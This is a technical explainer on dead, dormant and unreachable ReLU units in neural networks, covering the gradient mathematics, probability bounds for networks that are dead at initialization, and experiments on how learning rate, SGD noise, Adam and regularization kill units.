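# Dead and never-activated neurons in trained neural networks

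## What dead units are and why they stop learning

A dead unit, called a dead neuron in most papers, is a hidden unit of an artificial neural network that outputs zero on all of its training data. Training can no longer change it in the usual way, because the signal that adjusts a unit's weights is zero whenever the unit outputs zero. The problem, usually called "dying ReLU", occurs mainly in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

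In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through OPT, a family of language models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, over 70% of the units never fired. The weights of those units are still in the model, and it isn't obvious what they are.

### The unit and its weights

A neural network turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another through a chain of layers. The layers that matter here are MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layers). An MLP layer maps its input vector to a larger number of hidden units and then back to the original size. In the Base version of the language model T5, the vector has 768 entries and the layer has 3,072 units. Each unit $i$ computes a weighted sum of the input plus a bias, the pre-activation $z_i$, and applies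 ReLU to it. The layer's output $y$ adds up what the units contribute:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = \max(0, z_i), \qquad y = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The input weights $w_i$, together with the bias, determine which inputs make the unit fire. The output weights $v_i$ are the vector that the unit adds to the layer's output when it fires. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) write the layer as the same sum, without the bias. Units in a layer share none of these weights, so one unit can stop learning while the rest of the layer keeps learning, as Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aurora*.

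In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. In each block, an attention layer first adds information from other tokens to this stream, and then an MLP layer adds its own output. A normalization step rescales the vector before it enters either layer. In models built like GPT-2, the MLP holds roughly two thirds of each block's weights, according to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026). Each MLP unit adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, so a unit at zero adds nothing.

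### Why a silent unit gets no gradient

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For every weight, an algorithm computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved, and an optimizer then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$ on one token. The chain rule gives the gradients for unit $i$:

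$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (g \cdot v_i)\, \mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = (g \cdot v_i)\, \mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)$$

The slope $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. So if the pre-activation is negative, the gradient for the output weights is zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = 0$, and the gradients for the input weights and the bias are zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i) = 0$. They remain zero however large a bad prediction makes $g$. Training sums these gradients over a batch of tokens, so a unit can still learn from the batch if it fires on at least one token, but its total gradient is zero if it fires on none.

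Suppose a unit has two inputs, input weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, a large negative bias $b = -5$ and output weights $v = (2, -1)$. On the input $x = (1, 2)$, its pre-activation is $0.6 + 1.6 - 5 = -2.8$, so it outputs zero. Let $g = (1, -1)$, so $g \cdot v = 3$. If the bias were $-1$, the pre-activation would be 1.2, and the gradients would be $(3, 6)$ for the input weights, 3 for the bias and $(1.2, -1.2)$ for the output weights. With a bias of $-5$, all five gradients are zero, including the gradient for the bias that keeps the unit off.

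Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two values: a gate, which is an activation function applied to one weighted sum, and a second weighted sum. These units can still stop learning if the gate is a ReLU. In the equations of *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), a gate value of zero makes the gradient zero for the output weights and for the second set of input weights. The gradient for the gate's own weights is also zero, because the slope of ReLU is zero there.

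Maas and colleagues warned in 2013 that gradient-based training "will not adjust the weights of a unit that never activates initially" (quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, 2022). Their remedy, Leaky ReLU, gives negative inputs a small slope so that some gradient always passes through.

### What can still move a frozen unit

A dead unit's weights can still change even when their gradient is zero. Many training runs use weight decay, which in its common form multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step, whatever the gradient is. Decay can gradually shrink a dead unit's weights toward zero, but it can't reactivate a unit like the one in the example. That unit's bias is negative, so shrinking the input weights leaves the pre-activation negative, whether or not the bias shrinks too.

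Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) seem to have observed this in *Stochastic activations*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with ReLU gates and a weight decay of 0.1, and found that a large fraction of the units had gate input weights less than a thousandth as long as the average in their layer. Weight decay is a plausible cause, though they didn't test it, and whether it is enough on its own depends on the learning rate. Over the run's roughly 47,000 steps, decay alone would shrink a weight that receives no gradient to about a thousandth of its starting size at the higher of the two learning rates the paper lists (0.003). At the lower one (0.0008), it would leave about 15%, and something else would have to explain the rest.

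A frozen unit can also come back because its inputs change. This can't happen in a network with a single hidden layer, because the unit's inputs are the data themselves, which stay fixed. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) states this as a lemma for a small network trained on two distinct inputs. A unit that is off on both inputs stays off, but one that is off on only one of them can later turn on for it, since the other input still supplies a gradient.

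In a deeper network, $x$ is the output of earlier layers, which keep learning. If they change so that the example unit receives $(4, 4)$ instead of $(1, 2)$, its pre-activation rises from $-2.8$ to $0.6$. The unit then fires and its gradients return, even though its own weights haven't changed. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) notes that this applies even to the first MLP layer of a transformer, because an attention layer and the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) come before it.

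The results from their six-layer model fit the idea. In the last layer, 12.5% of the units were silent on the first training batch, and 12.2% switched on during training. In the first layer, which has much less of the network below it, 3% were silent at the start and almost none came back. I would treat this as weak evidence, because a batch was only 8,192 tokens and some of the "silent" units may have been firing on other batches all along.

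Earlier layers don't receive a gradient for reviving a dead unit, either. The gradient that an MLP layer passes down to them is a sum over units, and each term includes the factor $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_i)$, which is zero for a dead unit. If the unit does become active again, that is a side effect of learning elsewhere. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) expect more deaths than revivals because an active unit's weights move freely and may drift or jump into the inactive region, but once there, the unit can come back only if the region's boundary shifts.

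### Silent, dead, dormant and unreachable units

Papers use "dead" for several different things, and it helps to run the example unit through them.

A unit is *silent* on a stated set of inputs if it never fires on any of them. The example unit is silent on every input whose two entries lie between $-3$ and $3$, because even $(3, 3)$ gives $4.2 - 5 = -0.8$. It is *dead* if all the inputs it receives in training lie in that range, since it then gets no gradient. If this was true before the first training step, the unit is *born dead*. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses that term for whole networks that compute a constant before any training. The unit is *dormant* if ordinary inputs leave it silent but an unusual input, such as one that produces $(4, 4)$, makes it fire. It is *unreachable* if no possible input to the network produces a vector that activates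 it.

Normalization limits the size of a unit's input, so a sufficiently negative bias can make the unit unreachable. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, rescales a vector with $d$ entries to length $\sqrt{d}$. If we fold the learned scaling that follows into $w$, the pre-activation can never exceed $\lVert w \rVert \sqrt{d} + b$. For the example unit, this upper bound is $1.41 - 5 = -3.59$, so no input text could make it fire after such a normalization. An upper bound above zero doesn't prove that a unit can fire, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce the vector it needs.

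Whether a unit appears dead also depends on how many inputs it is tested on. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) gives the probability that a single ReLU unit fires on a random input as $\Phi(b / \lVert w \rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and counts the unit as dead when this probability falls below a chosen threshold. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the example unit fires about once in 3.5 million. It would probably stay silent in a test on one million inputs, but would fire about six times on average in a test on 20 million and be recorded as alive.

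A published count of dead units is therefore nearly always a count of silent ones. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define a unit as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive and remains so. In practice they check 512 training examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet, a larger image dataset. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) uses "dead" only for units that are inactive for all or almost all of training, and adds that this rarely happens. Voita and colleagues put "dead" in quotation marks and leave open whether their silent units can never fire or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in their data. In the terms defined above, these units could be unreachable or dormant.

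Units with smooth activation functions almost never output exactly zero, but they can be *near-dead*, meaning that their output and gradient stay close to zero without reaching it. In Lomeli and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models, 94.8% of the activations were zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU, a smooth alternative.

### Sparsity is a different quantity

Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's units that are zero on a given token. It is easy to mistake for a measure of dead units, and it can be very high in a layer that has none. Here are the activations of an invented layer with 20 units, on 20 tokens:

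| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | … | Unit 20 | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 95% |
| Token 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | … | 0 | 95% |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | … | 0 | 95% |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | 95% |
| Token 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0.4 | 95% |
| Tokens on which the unit fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | |

If each of a layer's 20 units fires on a different one of 20 tokens, every token leaves 19 units at zero, but every unit fires once and can learn. If unit 1 instead fires on all 20 tokens and the others never fire, the layer is still 95% sparse, but it has 19 silent units. Telling the two layers apart requires checking each unit across all the tokens, because a sparsity figure only summarizes how many units are active on each token.

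Layers in trained models can be sparse because many units stay inactive across all the tokens tested, or because different tokens activate different units. Li and colleagues found that only 2.7% of the units in a trained T5-Base were nonzero per token, averaged over layers. They then checked a released T5 model of the same size for dead units, using 409,600 tokens, and found none in the first layer. The least active unit there fired on about 0.001% of the tokens, or around four, and the other layers looked similar. Wild and Anderson's transformer shows both kinds of sparsity. Its first and last layers were about equally sparse per token, using 4.1% and 3.0% of their units, but over a whole batch the first layer used 13.3% of its units and the last used 95.6%.

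*BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU activation function. A layer could have that average whether many of its units were dead or none were.

### Three readings of the weights

One interpretation of a dead unit's weights is that they are random noise left over from initialization, perhaps shrunk by weight decay. This fits a born-dead unit best, since no gradient ever touched it. It fits less well if the unit learned for ten thousand steps before dying, because its weights still hold some of what it learned. If the noise interpretation is right, deleting dead units should not hurt performance, either immediately or after further training.

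Dormant and dead units can also be seen as spare capacity. A dormant unit already responds to something, even if the test data never contained it, and a dead unit could start learning again if new data or further training shifted its inputs. Deleting such units might therefore hurt the network later, even if it has no effect now. A unit that ordinary inputs never switch on is also a convenient place for an attacker to hide behaviour.

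Dead units may also cause errors when people try to understand a network by reading its weights. Voita and colleagues, for example, interpret active units by projecting their output weights onto the vocabulary, which lists the words each unit promotes or suppresses when it fires. The same calculation also produces a list for a dead unit, even though the unit never fires and so never promotes or suppresses those words.

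More than one of these readings can be true. Pure noise in a unit's weights could mislead someone interpreting them, and so could remnants of something the unit once did. Even a large count of silent units isn't enough to determine which readings are correct. That requires evidence about when the units fell silent and whether anything activates them.

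## Proofs about units that are dead at initialization

Most proofs about units that are dead before training begins cover plain feed-forward networks, where each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Most of these proofs are about dead layers, in which every unit is dead. A wide network can still work with a hundred dead units in each layer. But if a whole layer is dead, nothing after it depends on the input, so the whole network is dead and can only output a constant.

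### The chance that one input dies

Suppose a ReLU network has no biases and each weight is drawn independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. He initialization, the usual scheme for ReLU networks, does this with a normal distribution. For a fixed nonzero input $x$, a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x$ before the ReLU, and this value is negative with probability 1/2 because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. The layer's $N$ units have independent weights, so with probability $2^{-N}$ all of these values are negative and the layer outputs zero.

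If at least one unit fires, the next layer receives a nonzero vector and the same argument applies to it. If none fires, the next layer receives only zeros, and without biases every later layer outputs zeros too. The input has to survive each layer in turn, so the chance that it dies somewhere in $L$ layers is

$$P(\text{input dies}) = 1 - (1 - 2^{-N})^L$$

Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) prove this formula in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*. For ten layers, it gives $1 - 0.875^{10}$, or about 74%, at width 3, 27% at width 5 and 1% at width 10.

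### From one input to every input

A network is born dead only if every input dies. That can't be more likely than the death of one particular input, so the formula for one input is an upper bound on the probability that the network is born dead.

The bound can be quite loose. Suppose the input is a single number. Without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation, so there are only two cases to check, a positive input and a negative one. The first layer can't output zero for both, because each unit there is active for one sign or the other. Lu, Karniadakis and Su calculate the exact probabilities for width 2. For two layers, their method gives about 16%, while the upper bound is 44%.

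For larger widths they found no explicit formula and simulated a million random initializations for each estimate, again with one-dimensional inputs. In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu and colleagues later proved a lower bound for the same kind of network. For ten ReLU layers the figures are:

| Units per layer | Lower bound | Simulation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | over 60% | 74% |
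| 5 | 8% | over 10% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 1% | 1% |

The last simulated figure is probably too high. The later paper changes it to "less than 1%", and the bounds allow a value a hundred times smaller.

Training can still change the weights and biases after a born-dead network's last dead layer, but this only changes the constant the network outputs. Lu and colleagues prove that any gradient-based method ends at the best constant, which is the mean of the target for squared error and the median for absolute error. They trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to compute $|x|$, which two ReLU units can represent exactly. With He initialization, 93.6% of 1,000 runs ended with a network that outputs a constant. About 88% of such networks are born dead, so roughly 5.6% of the runs must have collapsed during training.

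### Limits in depth and width

Lu and colleagues prove that, at any fixed width, the probability that a network is born dead tends to 1 as it gets deeper. From the second layer on, a unit's inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. A unit whose weights and bias are all negative is therefore dead whatever the earlier layers do. There is a tiny chance that every unit in a layer is like this. With the width fixed, that chance is the same for every layer, so in a deep enough network it almost certainly happens in at least one layer.

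At a fixed depth, the probability tends to 0 as the layers get wider. This follows from the upper bound, because $1 - (1 - 2^{-N})^L \le L\,2^{-N}$. A width of $N = \log_2(L/\delta)$ is therefore enough to keep the risk below $\delta$. (The paper's introduction swaps depth and width in this formula, but the corollary is correct.) A network with 100 layers needs 14 units per layer to keep the risk under 1%, and one with 1,000 layers needs 17. The risk is therefore confined to very narrow networks, which are used, for example, to solve partial differential equations.

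### The dead set of a layer

Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, describe the same events geometrically. A single unit is silent on a half-space, the set of all $x$ with $w \cdot x + b \le 0$. A layer outputs zero where the half-spaces of all its units overlap:

$$D = \{x : w_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \text{ for every unit } i\}$$

A layer's dead set is the set of inputs on which all its units are silent. If the layer has as many units as inputs and no biases, this set is a convex cone with its tip at the origin. For example, two units in the plane with input weights $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are both silent in a 45-degree wedge, which is an eighth of the plane. Averaged over random weights, the wedge covers a quarter of the plane. For $N$ units, the average share is $2^{-N}$.

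A layer is dead when all the inputs it receives lie inside its cone. For a network with $k$ layers of width $n$, Rister and Rubin bound the probability that this doesn't happen in any layer:

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^k \;\le\; P(\text{network alive}) \;\le\; (1 - 2^{-n^2-n})^{k-1}$$

The lower bound on the probability that a network is alive is the probability that one chosen input survives, since one surviving input is enough. The upper bound comes from layers in which all $n^2 + n$ weights and biases are negative. The previous layer's outputs have no negative entries, so such a layer maps all of them to zero.

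For ten layers of width 3, the bounds are 26% and 99.8%. Where a network falls between them depends on the data. With a single data point, the lower bound is exact. A network is less likely to be dead for every input when the inputs are more varied, but depth reduces their variety, because each ReLU layer tends to bring different inputs closer together, until the network is alive or dead for all of them together. In simulations with 1,024 random data points and up to 256 layers, the probability moved toward the lower bound as the networks got deeper. The proof that it converges to that bound when width and depth grow together is less secure, because it assumes that the relative spread of the outputs shrinks fast enough, which the simulated networks didn't clearly show.

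The lower bound is also the expected share of the data that survives. In a network with ten layers of width 5, 27% of inputs die on average, including some in networks that are still alive.

### Dead units in a living layer

Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, count individual dead units. They begin with one hidden layer and data that fill a ball around the origin. If a unit's bias is zero, the boundary between its inactive and active sides passes through the center of the ball, so the unit is active on half of the ball and is not born dead. A random bias shifts the boundary, sometimes so far that all the data lie on the inactive side and the unit is born dead.

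With one-dimensional inputs between $-1$ and 1, a unit is born dead if $b < -|w|$. When $w$ and $b$ come from the same normal distribution, the point $(w, b)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition holds in a quarter of the plane, so a layer of 500 units will have 125 born-dead units on average. Born-dead units are mostly a problem for low-dimensional data. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, the general formula gives a unit a 15% probability of being born dead in two dimensions and 0.5% in ten.

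A network of this kind, trained to fit a sum of two sine waves, finished with 127 dead units, about a quarter of the total. This was close to the 125 expected before training, as expected if dead units in a first hidden layer can never come back. A network with zero biases finished with only 3 dead units but fit the curve worse, because all its boundaries started at the origin and training got stuck before spreading them over the data.

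Shin and Karniadakis call a dead unit in a deeper layer permanently dead if no change in the outputs of earlier layers could activate it, and tentatively dead otherwise. A unit is permanently dead, for example, if neither its bias nor any of its weights is positive. With 16 inputs and symmetric random weights and bias, the chance of this is one in 131,072. The example unit from the previous section, with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a bias of $-5$, would be only tentatively dead, since large enough inputs still activate it. But if every unit in a layer is dead, gradient-based training cannot revive any of the network's dead units.

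### What each remedy guarantees

Greater width has the simplest guarantee, the logarithmic formula above, but it applies only to the network as a whole, and individual units can still be born dead.

Lu and colleagues propose an asymmetric initialization. For each unit after the first layer, they pick one of its weights or its bias at random and draw that number from a distribution that is never negative. Since the unit's inputs are never negative either, this raises the unit's pre-activation. The scheme provably lowers an upper bound on the probability that the network is born dead, but that probability still tends to 1 with depth. In ten-layer networks of width 2, about 22% were born dead instead of 88%. On the $|x|$ task, 40.3% of the runs ended as a constant, so about 18% must have collapsed after starting alive. According to *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear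 Regions at Initialization* (2023), a later asymmetric scheme called RAAI makes collapse much rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

In sign correction, Rister and Rubin pass the training set through the network one layer at a time. If a layer kills more than half of the inputs that have survived so far, they reverse the sign of all its weights and biases. An input killed by the layer had only negative pre-activations there, and the reversal makes them positive, so the input survives. With $M$ inputs and $k$ layers, at least $\lfloor M/2^k \rfloor$ inputs survive. For 1,024 inputs, this guarantees only one survivor after ten layers and none after eleven, but far more survived in the simulations.

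A layer can also be built so that its dead set is empty. *Farkas layers* (Pooladian, Finlay and Oberman, 2019) sets one unit's input weights to minus the sum of the others' and chooses its bias so that the layer's biases have a positive sum. The pre-activations then have that same positive sum on every input, so at least one of them is positive. This holds throughout training because it is built into the layer, but it guarantees only one active unit per input.

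In a 101-layer image classifier without batch normalization, the method reduced the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, from 25.3% to 15.4%. With batch normalization it made almost no difference. Pooladian and colleagues themselves consider a fully dead layer highly unlikely in a deep network, so the improvement probably has some other cause.

With batch normalization, practically no unit can be silent on a whole batch before training changes the learned shift that follows the normalization. Batch normalization subtracts from each unit's pre-activation its average over the batch. The new values average zero, so unless they are all equal, at least one is positive. Lu, Karniadakis and Su found that batch normalization let narrow networks avoid collapse in training, as did SELU, an activation function that doesn't cut off negative values. Dropout and weight normalization didn't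 help. Initializing with orthogonal weight matrices barely lowered the probability of a born-dead network.

In *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, Chen, Hao and He (2021) repeatedly re-initialize randomly chosen layers and prove that the probability of a born-dead network goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. But they point out that almost all the weights become positive in that limit, which makes the network linear and defeats the purpose. A few rounds can still help. On a two-dimensional task with a 20-layer network of width 4, 22.9% of runs avoided collapse with He initialization, compared with 98.9% after eight rounds.

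In *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) initialize weights with a fixed orthogonal matrix designed to turn mostly positive inputs into mostly positive outputs. They don't derive a probability of being born dead, and their argument for deep networks leaves out the ReLUs.

Only Shin and Karniadakis aim their remedy at individual units. They assign each unit a training input $x_j$ and set the bias to $b = -w \cdot x_j + |\varepsilon|$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The pre-activation on $x_j$ is then $|\varepsilon|$, so the unit fires on at least that input unless the noise is zero. The method is for networks with one hidden layer and at least as many units as training inputs. Units can still die during training, as 17 of the 500 did in the sine-wave experiment.

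### What carries over to transformers

The risk of a born-dead network is negligible in a transformer. For the 3,072 units of a T5-Base layer, $2^{-N}$ is about $10^{-925}$. Residual connections don't prevent units from dying, but even if a whole MLP layer were dead, the residual stream would carry its vector past that layer, so the later layers would not die as a result. Rister and Rubin make the same point about residual networks in general.

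The argument about permanent death fails for transformers too. It requires inputs that are never negative, but a transformer's MLP units receive a normalized vector with entries of both signs, so a unit with only negative weights can fire. But transformers also lack the protection of batch normalization, because their normalization works on one token at a time and doesn't ensure that a unit fires on any input.

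Single units can therefore be silent at initialization, and the number that are depends on how similar the inputs are. Consider a unit with normally distributed weights and no bias, and a batch of 8,192 vectors of equal length. If the vectors are all at right angles, the chance that the unit is silent on all of them is $2^{-8192}$. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 8,193, and at 0.9 it is about 10%. Very similar inputs could explain the initial silent shares of 3% and 12.5% in Wild and Anderson's transformer, but this is a conjecture.

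The weights of units that are dead at initialization are untrained noise, but a biased sample of it. If the inputs share a common direction, the dead units are the ones whose weights happen to point away from it. The average of those weights would show a clear pattern, which someone inspecting the weights could easily mistake for something the network had learned.

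## Experiments on learning rate, noise and optimizers in small networks

Unlike born-dead units, units that die partway through training have weights that have already learned something. Researchers have mostly studied the causes of these deaths in small image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train many times with one setting changed.

### How one step can silence a unit

The example unit from the first section, with input weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the milder bias of $-1$, has a pre-activation of 1.2 on the input $(1, 2)$. The gradients on this input are $(3, 6)$ for the input weights and 3 for the bias. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the pre-activation on this input only to 1.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weights to $(0.3, 0.2)$ and the bias to $-1.3$. The unit is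 then silent on every input whose entries lie between 0 and 2, including $(2, 2)$, where its pre-activation was 1.8 before the step. If all the training inputs lie in that range, the unit is dead.

In general, a step of size $\eta$ on the input $x$ changes the pre-activation on another input $x'$ by

$$\Delta z(x') = -\eta\,(g \cdot v)\,(x \cdot x' + 1)$$

where the 1 comes from the bias. If inputs have no negative entries, as with pixel brightness or the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer, $x \cdot x'$ can't be negative. A step that lowers the pre-activation on one input then lowers it on all of them. If the inputs are centered on zero, the same step raises it on some inputs. The product $x \cdot x'$ also tends to grow with the number of inputs to the unit, its fan-in, and *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) ties how many units stay alive to the product of fan-in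 and learning rate. But an offset in the inputs isn't necessary, since earlier work cited there found that a high learning rate can kill units even when the inputs are centered.

An upward push of the same size does less lasting harm. It can make the unit fire on every input, which turns it into a linear function, but the unit still receives gradients that can correct it in later steps, whereas a unit that a downward push has silenced on every input receives none.

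In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to memorize random labels for MNIST images of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels. At first, the network mainly had to become less confident in its old answers, and the updates tended to raise or lower a first-layer unit's pre-activation on all training inputs together. The number of dead units jumped, but some recovered as the gradients became more varied.

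Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, tested large steps by multiplying the learning rate for a single unit's input weights on ten separate steps while the rest of the network trained normally. The network was a small CIFAR-10 classifier with a base learning rate of 0.01. Most of the plain ReLU units survived, and many became more important to the network. Their pre-activations had spread out in both directions, so the positive values still carried information. But in one layer two of the four units reacted differently, and Evci shows one of them dying, with all its pre-activations shifted below zero. The network reached 61% accuracy with or without the enlarged steps.

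Units with batch normalization before the ReLU were more likely to die, and larger multipliers killed more units. However, Evci calls a unit dead if replacing its output with a constant barely changes the loss. A unit can meet that definition and still fire, so these results don't show how many units were silent. Overshooting also occurs in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into separate features. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), very high learning rates push more features below zero in a single step.

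### Noise that stops once a unit is dead

Even if no single step is large enough to kill a unit, many small ones can. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step contains some noise. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model a unit as a random walk that stops permanently when it reaches zero. If it starts at distance $w_0$ from zero and the learning rate is $\eta$, the probability that it is still alive at time $t$ is

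$$P(\text{alive}) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. For $w_0 = 1$, the probability is 68% when $\eta t = 1$ and 8% when $\eta t = 100$. Every unit dies eventually in this model. In real networks, deaths level off, because the gradients shrink as the network fits its training data.

Their second model explains why noise can also pull weights toward zero. If each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, the average weight grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind leaves a weight at 90% of its original size, so a typical weight shrinks.

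To test the role of noise, researchers trained a network with layers of 100, 300 and 10 units on 10,000 MNIST images, one image at a time. In one version, they subtracted the gradient for the whole dataset from the gradient for each image. This removed the learning signal and left only SGD noise, yet about as many units died as in ordinary training. Far fewer died when they replaced the SGD noise with Gaussian noise on all the weights. When they instead added Gaussian noise to ordinary training updates, dead units accumulated much faster if only live units received the noise.

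SGD noise can't move dead units, but Gaussian noise applied to every weight keeps moving them, and some become active again. These results also suggest that a useful unit may die simply because it was close to the boundary between active and dead.

### Deaths in a full-sized image classifier

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues ran their main experiments on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Its convolutional layers contain 3,904 filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in an image. They treat a filter as one unit and count it as inactive if its activations stay below 0.01 in absolute value. This threshold also includes filters that fire very weakly and still receive a gradient, so some "dead" filters may only be near-dead.

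With the Adam optimizer, the number of inactive filters rose suddenly early in training, then fluctuated a little and settled. A significant fraction of the filters died, especially at high learning rates. Filters also became inactive with Leaky ReLU and with Swish, a smooth activation function.

They also varied other settings:

- **Learning rate and batch size.** A higher learning rate or a smaller batch killed more filters, with the number of training steps held constant. Both changes make SGD noisier, as their explanation requires, but a higher learning rate also makes every step larger.
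- **Regularization.** Stronger penalties on the size of the weights killed more filters, both with Adam and with SGD with momentum.
- **Width.** Wider networks lost a larger share of their filters, but still ended up with more live ones.

The effect of regularization is easiest to see in batch normalization, which ResNet-18 applies before each ReLU. Batch normalization standardizes a filter's pre-activation over the batch to a value $\hat z$, then computes $\gamma \hat z + \beta$ with a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.1$, the filter fires whenever $\hat z$ exceeds 0.2. If a penalty shrinks $\gamma$ to 0.02 and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, $\hat z$ has to exceed 5, which for normally distributed values happens about three times in ten million. The filter can therefore almost stop firing without any large step. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use this effect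 deliberately in their pruning method by penalizing the scales but not the shifts.

Comparing the filters that were dead at earlier points in training with those dead later showed how many revived. Over 99% of the filters that died under Adam never came back, while about 75% of those that died under SGD with momentum were still dead at the end. Revivals happened mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most revived filters soon died again.

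These figures probably understate revival in ordinary training. The runs included an extra penalty on the scales, which keeps pushing filters toward inactivity, and the comparison covers only the period after step 15,000 of roughly 98,000. The measure can also miss revivals when the number of dead filters is falling, because it divides the overlap between the two sets by the size of the smaller set. If 100 filters are dead at one point and only 60 of them are dead later, with no new deaths, the overlap is 60 out of 60 even though 40 filters have revived.

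In a pruning experiment, permanently removing dead filters every 1,000 steps barely changed the final accuracy with either optimizer, so the filters that would have revived would have contributed little. This counts against the idea that dead units are spare capacity, at least while the network keeps training on the same data. It doesn't show whether they would have helped with a new task.

Forcing more units to die can reduce accuracy, though. In ResNet-50, a larger network trained with Adam on ImageNet, the method removed about 62% of the units and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%.

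### Adam after a quiet spell

More filters died with Adam than with SGD with momentum. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of $g^2$:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (usually 0.9 and 0.999) determine how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's two averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this correction soon becomes negligible. A weight with a constant gradient moves by the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient.

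Now suppose a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time, so that $m$ and $v$ are both close to zero, and then a single spike of size $g$ arrives. The averages become $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$, so the step has size

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001}\,|g|} \approx 3.2\,\eta$$

The size of the spike cancels out, as long as it is much larger than $\epsilon$. Even if the gradient is zero from then on, $m$ shrinks by only 10% per step and $\sqrt v$ by about 0.05%, so each further step is about 90% as long as the one before. The total distance is

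$$\frac{3.2\,\eta}{1 - 0.9/\sqrt{0.999}} \approx 32\,\eta$$

If the first step silences a unit, its gradient becomes zero, but momentum still moves each weight by about another 29 times the learning rate in the same direction. This pushes the unit further into the region where it can't learn. Plain SGD would leave the unit where the first step put it.

The effect can be large. If a unit has 1,024 inputs that average 0.5, the learning rate is 0.001, and a spike pushes all the weights down, the first step lowers the pre-activation by about 1.6 and the full movement lowers it by about 16. Pre-activations are typically around 1 in magnitude at initialization. Each weight moves by 0.032 in total, compared with a typical initial size of 0.044 under He initialization, so the push would also be visible in the unit's weights.

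A gradient spike can cause a large step even if the gradient wasn't exactly zero beforehand. If the gradient had been fluctuating around zero, a spike 100 times its usual size gives a first step of about 3.0 times the learning rate, but a spike ten times its usual size gives a first step only about equal to the learning rate.

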